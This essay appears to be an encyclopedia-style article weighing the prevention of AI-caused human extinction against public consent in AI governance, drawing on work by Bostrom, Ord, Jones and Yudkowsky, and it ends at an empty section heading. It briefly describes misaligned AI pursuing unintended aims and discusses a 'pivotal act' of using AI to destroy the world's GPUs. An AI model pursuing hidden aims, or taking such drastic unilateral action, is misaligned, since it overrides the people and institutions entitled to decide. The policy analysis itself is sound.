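# Preventing Human Extinction from AI and Giving the Public a Say: Which Should Come First?

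## The two goals and where they can conflict

Preventing human extinction and giving the public a say are two aims in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use the technology. Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Many of them fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend, and they want survival to come before every other aim. Other people object that a few companies and governments are making choices for all of humanity without asking, and they regard that as wrong in itself, however well the choices turn out. Many people share both concerns but disagree about which aim should give way when the two conflict, and about how often that happens.

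### Transformative AI and superintelligence

The technology in dispute is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term to help a grant-making organisation, the Open Philanthropy Project, decide what to fund. He also listed three concrete ways AI could qualify. It could do all the work needed from human scientists to develop another technology that changes society that much. It could perform, at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could directly cause a change of that size.

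The threshold remains vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several definitions of this kind and points out that it is far from obvious what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. This vagueness would be a serious problem for a law that had to define which projects need public approval. It matters less for arguments about extinction, which mostly concern systems well past any plausible threshold.

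Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a narrower idea than transformative AI. As Karnofsky stresses, AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. He suggests, for example, that surveillance could advance greatly if machines took over interpreting huge amounts of data. A government with such a tool might make itself very hard to remove, so the public could lose its power to decide long before anyone built a superintelligence.

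### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone under it lived a normal lifespan. Such a dictatorship is an example of lock-in, which means that a state of affairs, such as a set of rulers or values, has become practically impossible to reverse. The most likely route to lock-in is concentration of power, in which a person or small group that others cannot check controls decisive capabilities.

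Whether someone should support a policy can depend on which of these risks they want to reduce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving one government sole control of advanced AI cuts the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent but raises the chance of permanent dictatorship from 1 to 8 per cent. If these are the only existential risks, total existential risk rises from 11 to 13 per cent. Someone who says "safety first" and means preventing extinction should support the policy, but someone who means reducing existential risk should oppose it, at least if they consider extinction and permanent dictatorship equally bad, which many people would not.

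*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can), also distinguishes extinction from other existential risks. It says that preventing extinction would be a priority under most ethical and empirical views, and treats whether the other risks are priorities as a separate question.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys competing definitions of "existential catastrophe" and finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to. One choice is whether to judge a catastrophe *ex post*, by how history turned out, or *ex ante*, by the prospects at the time. If a world dictatorship looked unshakeable in its first year but fell by luck after two centuries, it would be a catastrophe *ex ante* but perhaps not *ex post*. Anyone choosing an AI policy today can only judge *ex ante*.

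### What "democratising AI" can mean

The term "democratise" causes as much confusion. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that AI companies mean when they promise to "democratise" the technology: wider use, wider involvement in development, wider distribution of profits, and wider influence over governance. Use and development are both forms of access, so there are three ideas to distinguish: access to the technology, a share of the benefits, and a say in decisions.

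When Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, used the motto "AI by the people, for the people", it meant access. Anyone who accepted its terms could download and modify the model. The proposed Windfall Clause would share the benefits of AI instead. An AI firm would bind itself to donate part of its profits once they passed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, for example 1 per cent. Neither arrangement gives anyone a vote, so a person could use a chatbot every day and receive a monthly cheque from its maker without having any influence on what the company builds next.

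Giving the public a say in decisions about AI can even reduce access to it. Seger and colleagues note that an AI tool for discovering drugs would greatly help mainly pharmaceutical researchers, while others could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. A public that understood this might well vote to restrict the tool. Seger and colleagues think access and profit-sharing are worth having only where they fit the interests and values of the people they affect, so they put democratising governance ahead of both.

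In the dispute over survival and participation, democratic participation means the power of ordinary people, directly or through representatives, to influence or decide whether anyone builds AI, who does, how fast and for what purposes. Many warnings against "democratising" AI are really warnings against open access. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and a week later somebody leaked them. The leak is a reason to worry about releasing dangerous models, but not an argument against letting citizens decide whether to release them.

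Public participation matters partly because it helps give decision-makers legitimacy, meaning the right to decide, which is separate from how good their decisions are. An elected parliament has a better claim to decide than a usurper, even if the usurper would make wiser decisions.

### Which decisions, and how much of a say

There are at least five decisions to make about transformative AI: whether to build it at all, how fast to go, who builds it, whose values it follows, and who benefits. The risk of extinction is most relevant to the first three, while the last two strongly affect what life would be like if humanity survives.

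Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a test for when a company or government should hand a decision over to a democratic process. The moral case is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the burden of the process. One of their examples is the choice of safety thresholds that a developer must meet before releasing a more capable model. A project that might kill everybody affects third parties who cannot opt out. The burden of the process is harder to judge, because it includes delay, which can be dangerous.

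A "say" may also amount to very little. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes to rank eight degrees of participation: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She objected that consultation gives people no assurance that anyone will consider their views. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials who had already drafted a funding proposal asked an angry crowd to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, and presented this as participation in planning.

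Ovadya and colleagues built a similar scale for AI, from Level 0 to Level 5. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people. They mostly have in mind a democratic process like a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
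|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company or government writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the authority | The process produces recommendations, which the authority interprets as it sees fit |
| 2 | Specifies a full decision | The rules take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The rules take effect unless a procedure fixed in advance finds them unworkable |
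| 4 | Starts automatically under stated conditions | A binding process begins whenever a triggering event occurs, such as the deployment of a model |
| 5 | Governs the system of decision-making itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

Most of the familiar experiments rank low on this scale. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system, but the company kept control over how to use them, and Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at about Level 1. They place the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at Level 4, but note that the board was not designed to represent the public. A process can therefore be binding without being democratic. They also do not think a higher level is always better, since an authority that binds itself to an ill-informed or easily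 manipulated process may have to carry out a bad decision.

A public veto over a project fits awkwardly into the table because voters who held only a veto could halt a dangerous system but could not order one to be built. This makes the veto a fairly safe power to give the public where extinction is concerned, except where voters might use it to block a protective measure.

### Speed as a third goal

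Many clashes between survival and participation also involve speed. The Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing powerful technologies, describes a "transformative technology trilemma" of progress (advancing technological capabilities), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). According to the project, people who assume they must sacrifice one of these goals end up in one of three failures.

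Capitalist acceleration sacrifices safety for progress. Investors fund start-ups that build AI or biotechnology for growth, the public takes part only as consumers and investors, and few rules restrict firms that use gene editing on pathogens. Authoritarian technocracy sacrifices participation for safety. A few trusted bodies control the technology because they consider public involvement too slow, too dangerous or too hard to coordinate. An example is China's response to Covid, with its strict monitoring, the protests against it and its abrupt reversal. Shared stagnation sacrifices progress for participation. Its supporters want more direct and local decision-making and may call for a halt to investment in technology. The result is too little of what people need, such as new medicines or nuclear power.

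The Collective Intelligence Project says that such trade-offs "reliably" produce these failures, but it offers illustrations and no systematic evidence. The scheme also has a gap. A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. It sacrifices progress, often for the sake of safety, and none of the three failures describes that exchange. (The project's own hope is that better institutions can meet all three goals together.)

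The trilemma is still useful for separating two conflicts that people treat as one. Speed conflicts with safety because testing takes time, and with participation because informing people and letting them deliberate also takes time. Suppose a company says it cannot wait for a public decision because a less careful rival would overtake it. The danger to survival comes from the rival's refusal to wait, not from public participation. If both companies had to stop for the same six months, giving the public a say would delay progress by six months but might not reduce safety at all.

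The same worry arises between countries. Ovadya and colleagues discuss the objection that democratic processes would slow democracies down while non-democratic competitors continued at full speed. They reply that such processes need not be slow if people invest in improving them. That may be true, but it does not show that the processes could ever be fast enough for a race.

### A conflict and an agreement

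Some conflicts would remain even if nobody were racing. Imagine that engineers at an AI company discover that a widely used model will give working instructions for a lethal virus after an unusual sequence of requests. They can shut the service down, which would cut off hospitals that depend on it, or they can try a quick repair that may fail. Asking the public would mean describing the flaw, which would help attackers find it. A citizens' assembly would also take weeks, when the engineers have only hours. Most people would surely want the engineers to decide in secret. The public could still participate by settling beforehand who may act in an emergency and who must review the decision afterwards. But nobody can write rules for every emergency, and a company that may declare one in secret could abuse that power.

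Stopping a risky project serves both goals when the public wants it stopped and its builders want to continue. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, launched a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The signatories, more than 50,000 by the AI Safety Newsletter's count, want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that a poll released with the statement found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Some 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the unregulated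 status quo. Because the poll supports the institute's own campaign, the figures call for some caution. If they are roughly right, a public with a veto would stop the project, and extinction risk would fall, provided that the project really was dangerous and nobody resumed it elsewhere.

For now, people who care only about survival and people who care only about consent can sign the same statement. They would disagree if scientists declared superintelligence safe while voters still refused it, or if voters, hoping for cures and higher incomes, wanted it before scientists were sure it was safe.

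When the two goals conflict, some people would put survival first. Others consider public consent necessary, whatever assurances of safety they are given. A third group doubts that anyone has to choose, because they expect public participation to make survival more likely. The answer depends largely on what survival is worth if a few people decide the outcome, what the public wants, and whether having more decision-makers increases or reduces the danger. The hardest dispute is whether extreme danger can justify limiting democracy, for instance through epistocracy, in which better-informed people have more political power than others.

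## The case for putting survival first

People who put survival first usually see some value in public consent, but they think it should give way when the two conflict. They argue that extinction would be a far greater loss than any other, that the dead cannot decide anything, and that dangerous AI may arrive before the public has reached a decision.

### How large the loss would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the second war would leave nobody to live on it.

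In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on this idea. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten thousand trillion. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, has an expected gain of 100 million lives (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). Bostrom called this his most conservative estimate, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both gave him at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. With figures like these, even a tiny reduction in existential risk does more expected good than almost any other good deed.

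This result depends on counting a life that might begin in a million years the same as a life already under way. Counting only people now alive gives a much smaller figure. There are about 8 billion people alive today, so lowering extinction risk by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation, roughly as many as the Second World War killed. That is still an excellent reason to act. But lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves only 80 of them in expectation, and a government could easily find a better use for its money.

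Even someone who counts future people equally may doubt the larger number. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like Bostrom's inflate the value of reducing the risk. One way to inflate it is to assume that humanity will be safe for the rest of the billion years once the present danger has passed. If there were instead a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last about 100 more centuries, or 10¹¹ lives at a billion lives per century. Bostrom's tiny reduction in this century's risk would then be worth about 1,000 lives instead of 100 million.

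Many people also find arguments from huge numbers unconvincing. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a well-known book on existential risk. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, he said he had always found such arguments "a bit like a trick". He is moved by the long future, but he also offers other reasons. A catastrophe would almost certainly be terrible for everyone alive at the time. Each generation has also inherited its tools, knowledge and institutions from earlier ones, and arguably owes it to them to pass these on. A person needs to accept only one of these reasons to want to prevent extinction.

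Bostrom summed up his own position in a rule he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb and denied that it was absolute, since people have other moral ends. The rule also covers more than extinction. Bostrom considers a future that goes dismally and irreparably wrong to be a catastrophe of comparable seriousness, so his argument gives little support to anyone who would buy survival with a permanent tyranny. (How much survival under a few rulers would be worth is a dispute of its own.)

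He did not see public deliberation as a threat to any of this. He thought it plausible that most of the world's people would favour reducing existential risk if they thought it over. That may well be right, but it is a guess, and someone who acts on it without asking people is relying on his own judgment.

### Survive now, choose afterwards

One argument for putting survival first is about the order in which problems can be solved, and it requires no calculation. *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, argues that "our first priority should be to survive" because a civilisation that continues can still solve its other problems. If a parliament shares out the profits from AI unfairly, a later one can share them out again, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone.

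Bostrom adds that people may be deeply confused about what is worth wanting, so they have reason to keep their options open until they know better. This makes the argument attractive to people who want very different things from AI, such as socialists and libertarians, because they all need humanity to survive to get what they want.

Ord built the idea into a three-stage plan in which humanity would reach "existential security", reflect on what it wants, and then achieve it. *What is existential security*, a forum post consisting mostly of passages from his book, gives his definition of the first stage as a place where existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping it low is harder, since even a constant risk of 1 per cent per century eventually ends in catastrophe. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1 per cent, then 0.9, then 0.81), humanity would have a better than 90 per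 cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's enormous figures depend on a similar decline in risk.

The next stage is the "long reflection". In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines humanity, once safe, taking its time to consider which of the possible futures it wants. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry, Ord suggested this might last centuries or more, Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill perhaps a million years. If the reflection included everybody, the public would be giving up some influence now in exchange for a say in a much bigger decision later.

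That exchange is attractive only if the public does get its say later. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether humanity could ever reach that period of reflection, and *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* considers how people might carry out the plan badly, in ways its proposers didn't intend. Somebody would have to stop everyone else from taking irreversible steps, such as building their own superintelligence. One danger is that whoever held that power for thousands of years might not want to give it up when the reflection ended.

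The argument from order therefore best supports measures that later generations can undo, such as a ban on certain kinds of AI. It gives much weaker support to handing a company or government control that nobody could take back, because that, like extinction, would end most people's choices.

### When there may be no time to ask

Suppose, to take invented dates, that a company will have a dangerous system ready in eighteen months. A government needs six months to set up a citizens' assembly, a year to let it deliberate and another year to pass a law. However wise the law is, it arrives a year late. People who put survival first conclude that somebody must act sooner, with whatever mandate they already have. (Some find support for this in John Rawls's view that basic liberties take priority only under reasonably favourable conditions.)

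*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives reasons to think that the most important decisions will have to be made quickly. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks or months after a sufficiently advanced system first exists, because researchers can then study that system instead of weaker predecessors. A pause would help most at that point. But he also thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause for long by itself. A public process that began once the system existed would have to finish within those months.

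The obvious reply is to involve the public earlier. Citizens could decide in advance what tests an AI system must pass, or governments could agree on a pause and use the time to consult them.

The argument also depends on knowing roughly when the danger will arrive. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord went through 14 mistakes that people make about "AGI timelines", which are forecasts of when AI will match humans across most intellectual work. A government that waits until it is sure may act too late, but one that sets aside ordinary politics whenever an expert predicts disaster within two years may do so repeatedly.

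### How likely extinction is

The case for putting survival first grows stronger as the risk grows, and estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and in *The Precipice* he attributed most of this to misaligned AI, which he put at one in ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI.

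Larger groups tend to give lower figures. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5 or 10 per cent chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, depending on how they worded the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting nearer events, gave it 0.38 per cent.

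These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Ord's include permanent dystopias, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. The larger problem is that little evidence supports any of them. Ord can put natural risks, such as supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century partly because humanity has survived them for some 2,000 centuries. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Bostrom conceded that the estimates he reported "rely heavily on subjective judgment".

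A low estimate deserves the same suspicion. Bostrom points out that the chance of a serious flaw in a risk analysis can easily exceed the risk it reports. As an invented example, suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in ten. The risk to plan for is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the reported figure. This is a good reason for precaution, but a government cannot use it to work out whether the danger from AI is closer to 0.4 or 10 per cent. The difference matters because many people would give up far more liberty to avert a 10 per cent risk than a 0.4 per cent one.

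### Surveillance and the pivotal act

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered how much control humanity might need to survive. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anyone could have made them at home from sand or glass.

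Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing very harmful acts, the world cannot reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Leaving that condition might require highly effective preventive policing and strong global government. He imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones and officials watch for signs of a forbidden project.

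He did not recommend building this, and he acknowledged that such powers could serve a tyrant. He also set the threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a comparably severe economic collapse. Anyone who accepts the reasoning could therefore end up defending extreme surveillance as a way to prevent disasters that humanity would survive. Voters might approve such a system but find it much harder to vote out, because the people running it could watch every opponent.

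Others have looked to a "pivotal act", in which a single developer intervenes decisively to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky has argued for years that such an act may be necessary. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he gives the example of using an AI system to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He uses the example to illustrate the power needed and says it is not his plan. The reasoning is that one careful developer cannot save the world merely by making its own system safe, because everyone would still die if a careless rival built a deadly one six months later.

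The AI researcher Andrew Critch replied in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force has to recruit people who accept hostility toward the rest of the world. Outsiders then have good reason not to trust it or work with it. As the company grows, its staff also come to distrust one another, since new recruits may not share the founders' view of who the enemies are. Critch objected to a private developer planning to stop dangerous projects by force, and wanted institutions outside the company to be involved. He did not deny that somebody might have to stop such projects.

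This objection is persuasive because it is itself about survival. A rival or foreign government that learns of the plan has a reason to hurry, hide its work or strike first, so the plan could raise the risk years before anyone carries it out. Yudkowsky's side can answer that governments may fail to act at all, and that a distrusted rescuer is better than none. But for that answer to hold, the company would have to be right about the danger, its own system and everyone else's failure, and nobody outside it could check.

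### How much risk the gains could justify

If survival had absolute priority, no gain in wealth or health could justify any avoidable risk of extinction. But people accept some risk to their own lives when they drive to work or have surgery, and two lines of research suggest that they might sensibly accept some risk from AI too.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much extinction risk an economist's ideal planner would accept for the sake of growth. In its simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls his risk figures "completely made up". He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. Once it reaches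 ten, which is the 10 per cent growth divided by the 1 per cent risk, another year of AI is no longer worth the danger.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, doubling today's consumption adds as much wellbeing as all possible increases after that combined. The planner then stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner never runs the AI, even when gamma is 1.

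In Jones's second model, people take a single gamble when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each of three prizes.

| Gamma | 10 per cent yearly growth | The same growth, with death rates halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Unless gamma is close to 1, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction. Better health is worth a much larger risk, because it adds years of life, which extinction would take away. Halving the death rate in this model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

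Giving more weight to future generations can either raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives the distant future more weight, much as Bostrom's 2013 argument would suggest. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too.

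Jones acknowledges important omissions in his model, in which the planner cannot spend money on safety or wait for the danger to fall. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow a pause and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing is sometimes best. Jones's planner also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Parfit would have objected strongly, and Jones grants that many people share that instinct, which could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

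A further assumption is that society can make a collective decision about AI, which *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if!" This matters because people would choose differently from one another. Jones notes that the poor, who benefit most from extra consumption, should be more willing to gamble than the rich. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. The acceptable risk therefore depends partly on what people want and on whose interests the decision-maker serves, and expertise in AI can't settle either question.

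### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In his 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts far greater risks, even though he did so much to make existential risk a priority. He does so because he now asks only what would be best for people already alive. He argues that going without superintelligence is not safe for them either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

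In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying stays as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

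A patient might also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom lets safety improve over time. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. Humanity should then wait about nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and about eight months if it starts at 20. If safety work removes only a hundredth of the danger each year, the threshold rises to 69 per cent, because many people would die waiting for improvements that hardly come.

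Bostrom then adds more cautious assumptions, such as that people care less about distant years, or that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects a very long life. These usually lengthen the wait without changing the overall conclusion. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly, then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

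He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by driving research underground or into military programmes. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a mass political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. This is an argument for keeping the public at some distance from the decision, but it assumes that the public would be wrong to want superintelligence stopped for good.

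In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström described Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong expected people to quote the paper's calculation as a general case for speed, although the calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the standpoint of existing people all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. In a note above the forum version, he said he had put off the analysis aimed at minimising existential risk and might never write it.

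The missing analysis could reverse the conclusion. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that even a delay of several million years would be brief measured against everything humanity might achieve. Anyone who still counts future lives should be willing to wait much longer than nine years for a small improvement in safety. For people who count only the living, his models undermine the absolute priority of survival, provided that superintelligence would bring enormous gains in health.

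Even then, average life expectancy can rise while most people die. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people would still raise average life expectancy if the remaining 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years. Hardly anyone would call that a benefit to people now alive.

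Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would also make the best launch date earlier. An ill 80-year-old and a healthy 20-year-old could thus both reason correctly and want different launch dates, and his calculations cannot determine which of them has the right to impose the risk on the other.

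## The case for public consent as a condition

Some people hold that nobody has the right to impose a risk of extinction on others without their agreement. They think a project must have public consent before it starts, and that gains in safety or wealth can't make up for the lack of it. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without her consent wrongs her even if the operation goes well, and a higher success rate would not excuse him. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, so his critics can use his own comparison to argue that consent is required.

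People who take this view may care a great deal about survival. They disagree with those who put survival first when a project becomes safe enough to seem worth the risk, because they hold that the developer still has no right to take that risk without the public's consent.

### A risk imposed on everyone

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) bases the argument on AI executives' own statements. According to the article, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees a 25 per cent chance that the technology he is building will kill everyone. Elon Musk says 20 per cent, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind calls the chance "definitely non-zero". The author asks readers to imagine a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely stop him without first asking how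 much the fertiliser might raise crop yields.

The argument is that exposing people to a serious chance of death without their agreement wrongs them. Developers who expect a serious chance of catastrophe expose everyone on Earth to it, and nobody can escape it by moving. On this view, they need the agreement of everyone, or at least of people entitled to speak for everyone.

The percentages are guesses, and an executive who talks about AI going terribly wrong may not always mean extinction. But the argument still holds if the risk is far below 25 per cent. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent implies about 30 million expected deaths. Few governments would knowingly let a factory operate if it had a 0.38 per cent chance of killing everyone in the nearest town.

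A developer can reply that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces a 25 per cent risk if only careless companies compete, and 20 per cent if a careful one joins them. The careful company might then claim that it reduces the risk rather than adding to it. But every company in the race can think of itself as the careful one, and the public still faces a 20 per cent risk that it never accepted. Being the safer option does not remove the need for consent, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because a worse surgeon would otherwise do it.

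At least one developer has acknowledged that the complaint is reasonable. Truthdig quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the company was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held the elections. According to Truthdig, its board consists mostly of current and former executives, along with a retired general and a computer scientist.

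### What could count as consent

If the comparison with surgery is exact, every person must agree, which is hopeless in practice. If just one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals, and any one of them could stop the project. Requiring unanimity would also forbid driving, flying and most power stations, since they all expose bystanders to some risk of death.

People put up with those risks for reasons that don't apply well to a project with a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody. The chance that a stranger's car will kill a given pedestrian is small, nearly everyone gains from a world with cars, and voters can change the traffic laws. Such a project would put each person at much greater risk, and voters may have no way to stop it.

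A less obvious fault of unanimity is that it favours leaving things as they are. A woman dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure has not agreed to go without the cure. Defenders of consent can answer that she has no claim on other people's lives, just as a patient with failing kidneys may not take a kidney from a healthy stranger. Most people accept this about kidneys, but it is less clear that they would accept it if the danger to others were tiny and there were billions of patients.

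The usual substitute for unanimity is a majority vote, either direct or through representatives. Democracies sometimes impose a risk of death on a minority. Parliaments have sent conscripts to war, including men who had voted against the government and men too young to vote. If conscription is ever justified, then a majority may sometimes impose such a risk.

Still, people who lose a vote usually have reasons to accept the result, and extinction would remove those reasons. They may win next time and reverse the decision, and they expect some protection for their most basic interests however the vote goes. A majority may not vote to kill a minority, but it is less clear whether it may vote to run a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, including itself. Sharing the danger gives voters a reason to be careful. But some have less to lose than others, and in an ageing country the old and sick,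 who on Bostrom's account have less to lose, could outvote the young and healthy.

One compromise is to require more than a bare majority. Many countries already do this for constitutional changes, and the United States normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A similar rule could require two-thirds of voters to approve the launch of a superintelligence. Just over a third of voters could then block the launch and keep cures from everyone else. But it seems reasonable to make launching harder than refusing, because voters can reconsider a refusal the following year but could not reconsider a launch that killed them.

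Another approach is to ask what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. Bostrom's models of the best launch date could serve this purpose. Doctors rely on hypothetical agreement when a patient arrives unconscious because they cannot ask her, but most of the public can be asked.

Hypothetical agreement also has trouble producing a single answer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor appeal to a principle of this kind when they say that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They have in mind limits on AI development based on the belief that AI may wipe out humanity. Their principle applies to states rather than companies, but a developer's belief that superintelligence is worth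 the danger is just as controversial, and acting on it could do people much more harm than a loss of freedom. If reasonable people can reject both beliefs, the principle seems to count against both building and banning. Society has to do one or the other, so somebody still has to decide which side must prove its case.

Whatever the voting rule, consent means little if people do not know what they are agreeing to. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people have died in the same operation, but estimates of the chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction range from well below 1 per cent to near certainty. Voters may therefore be able to sensibly approve no more than a procedure, such as going ahead only after a system passes stated tests and independent inspectors confirm the results.

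### Other countries and people not yet born

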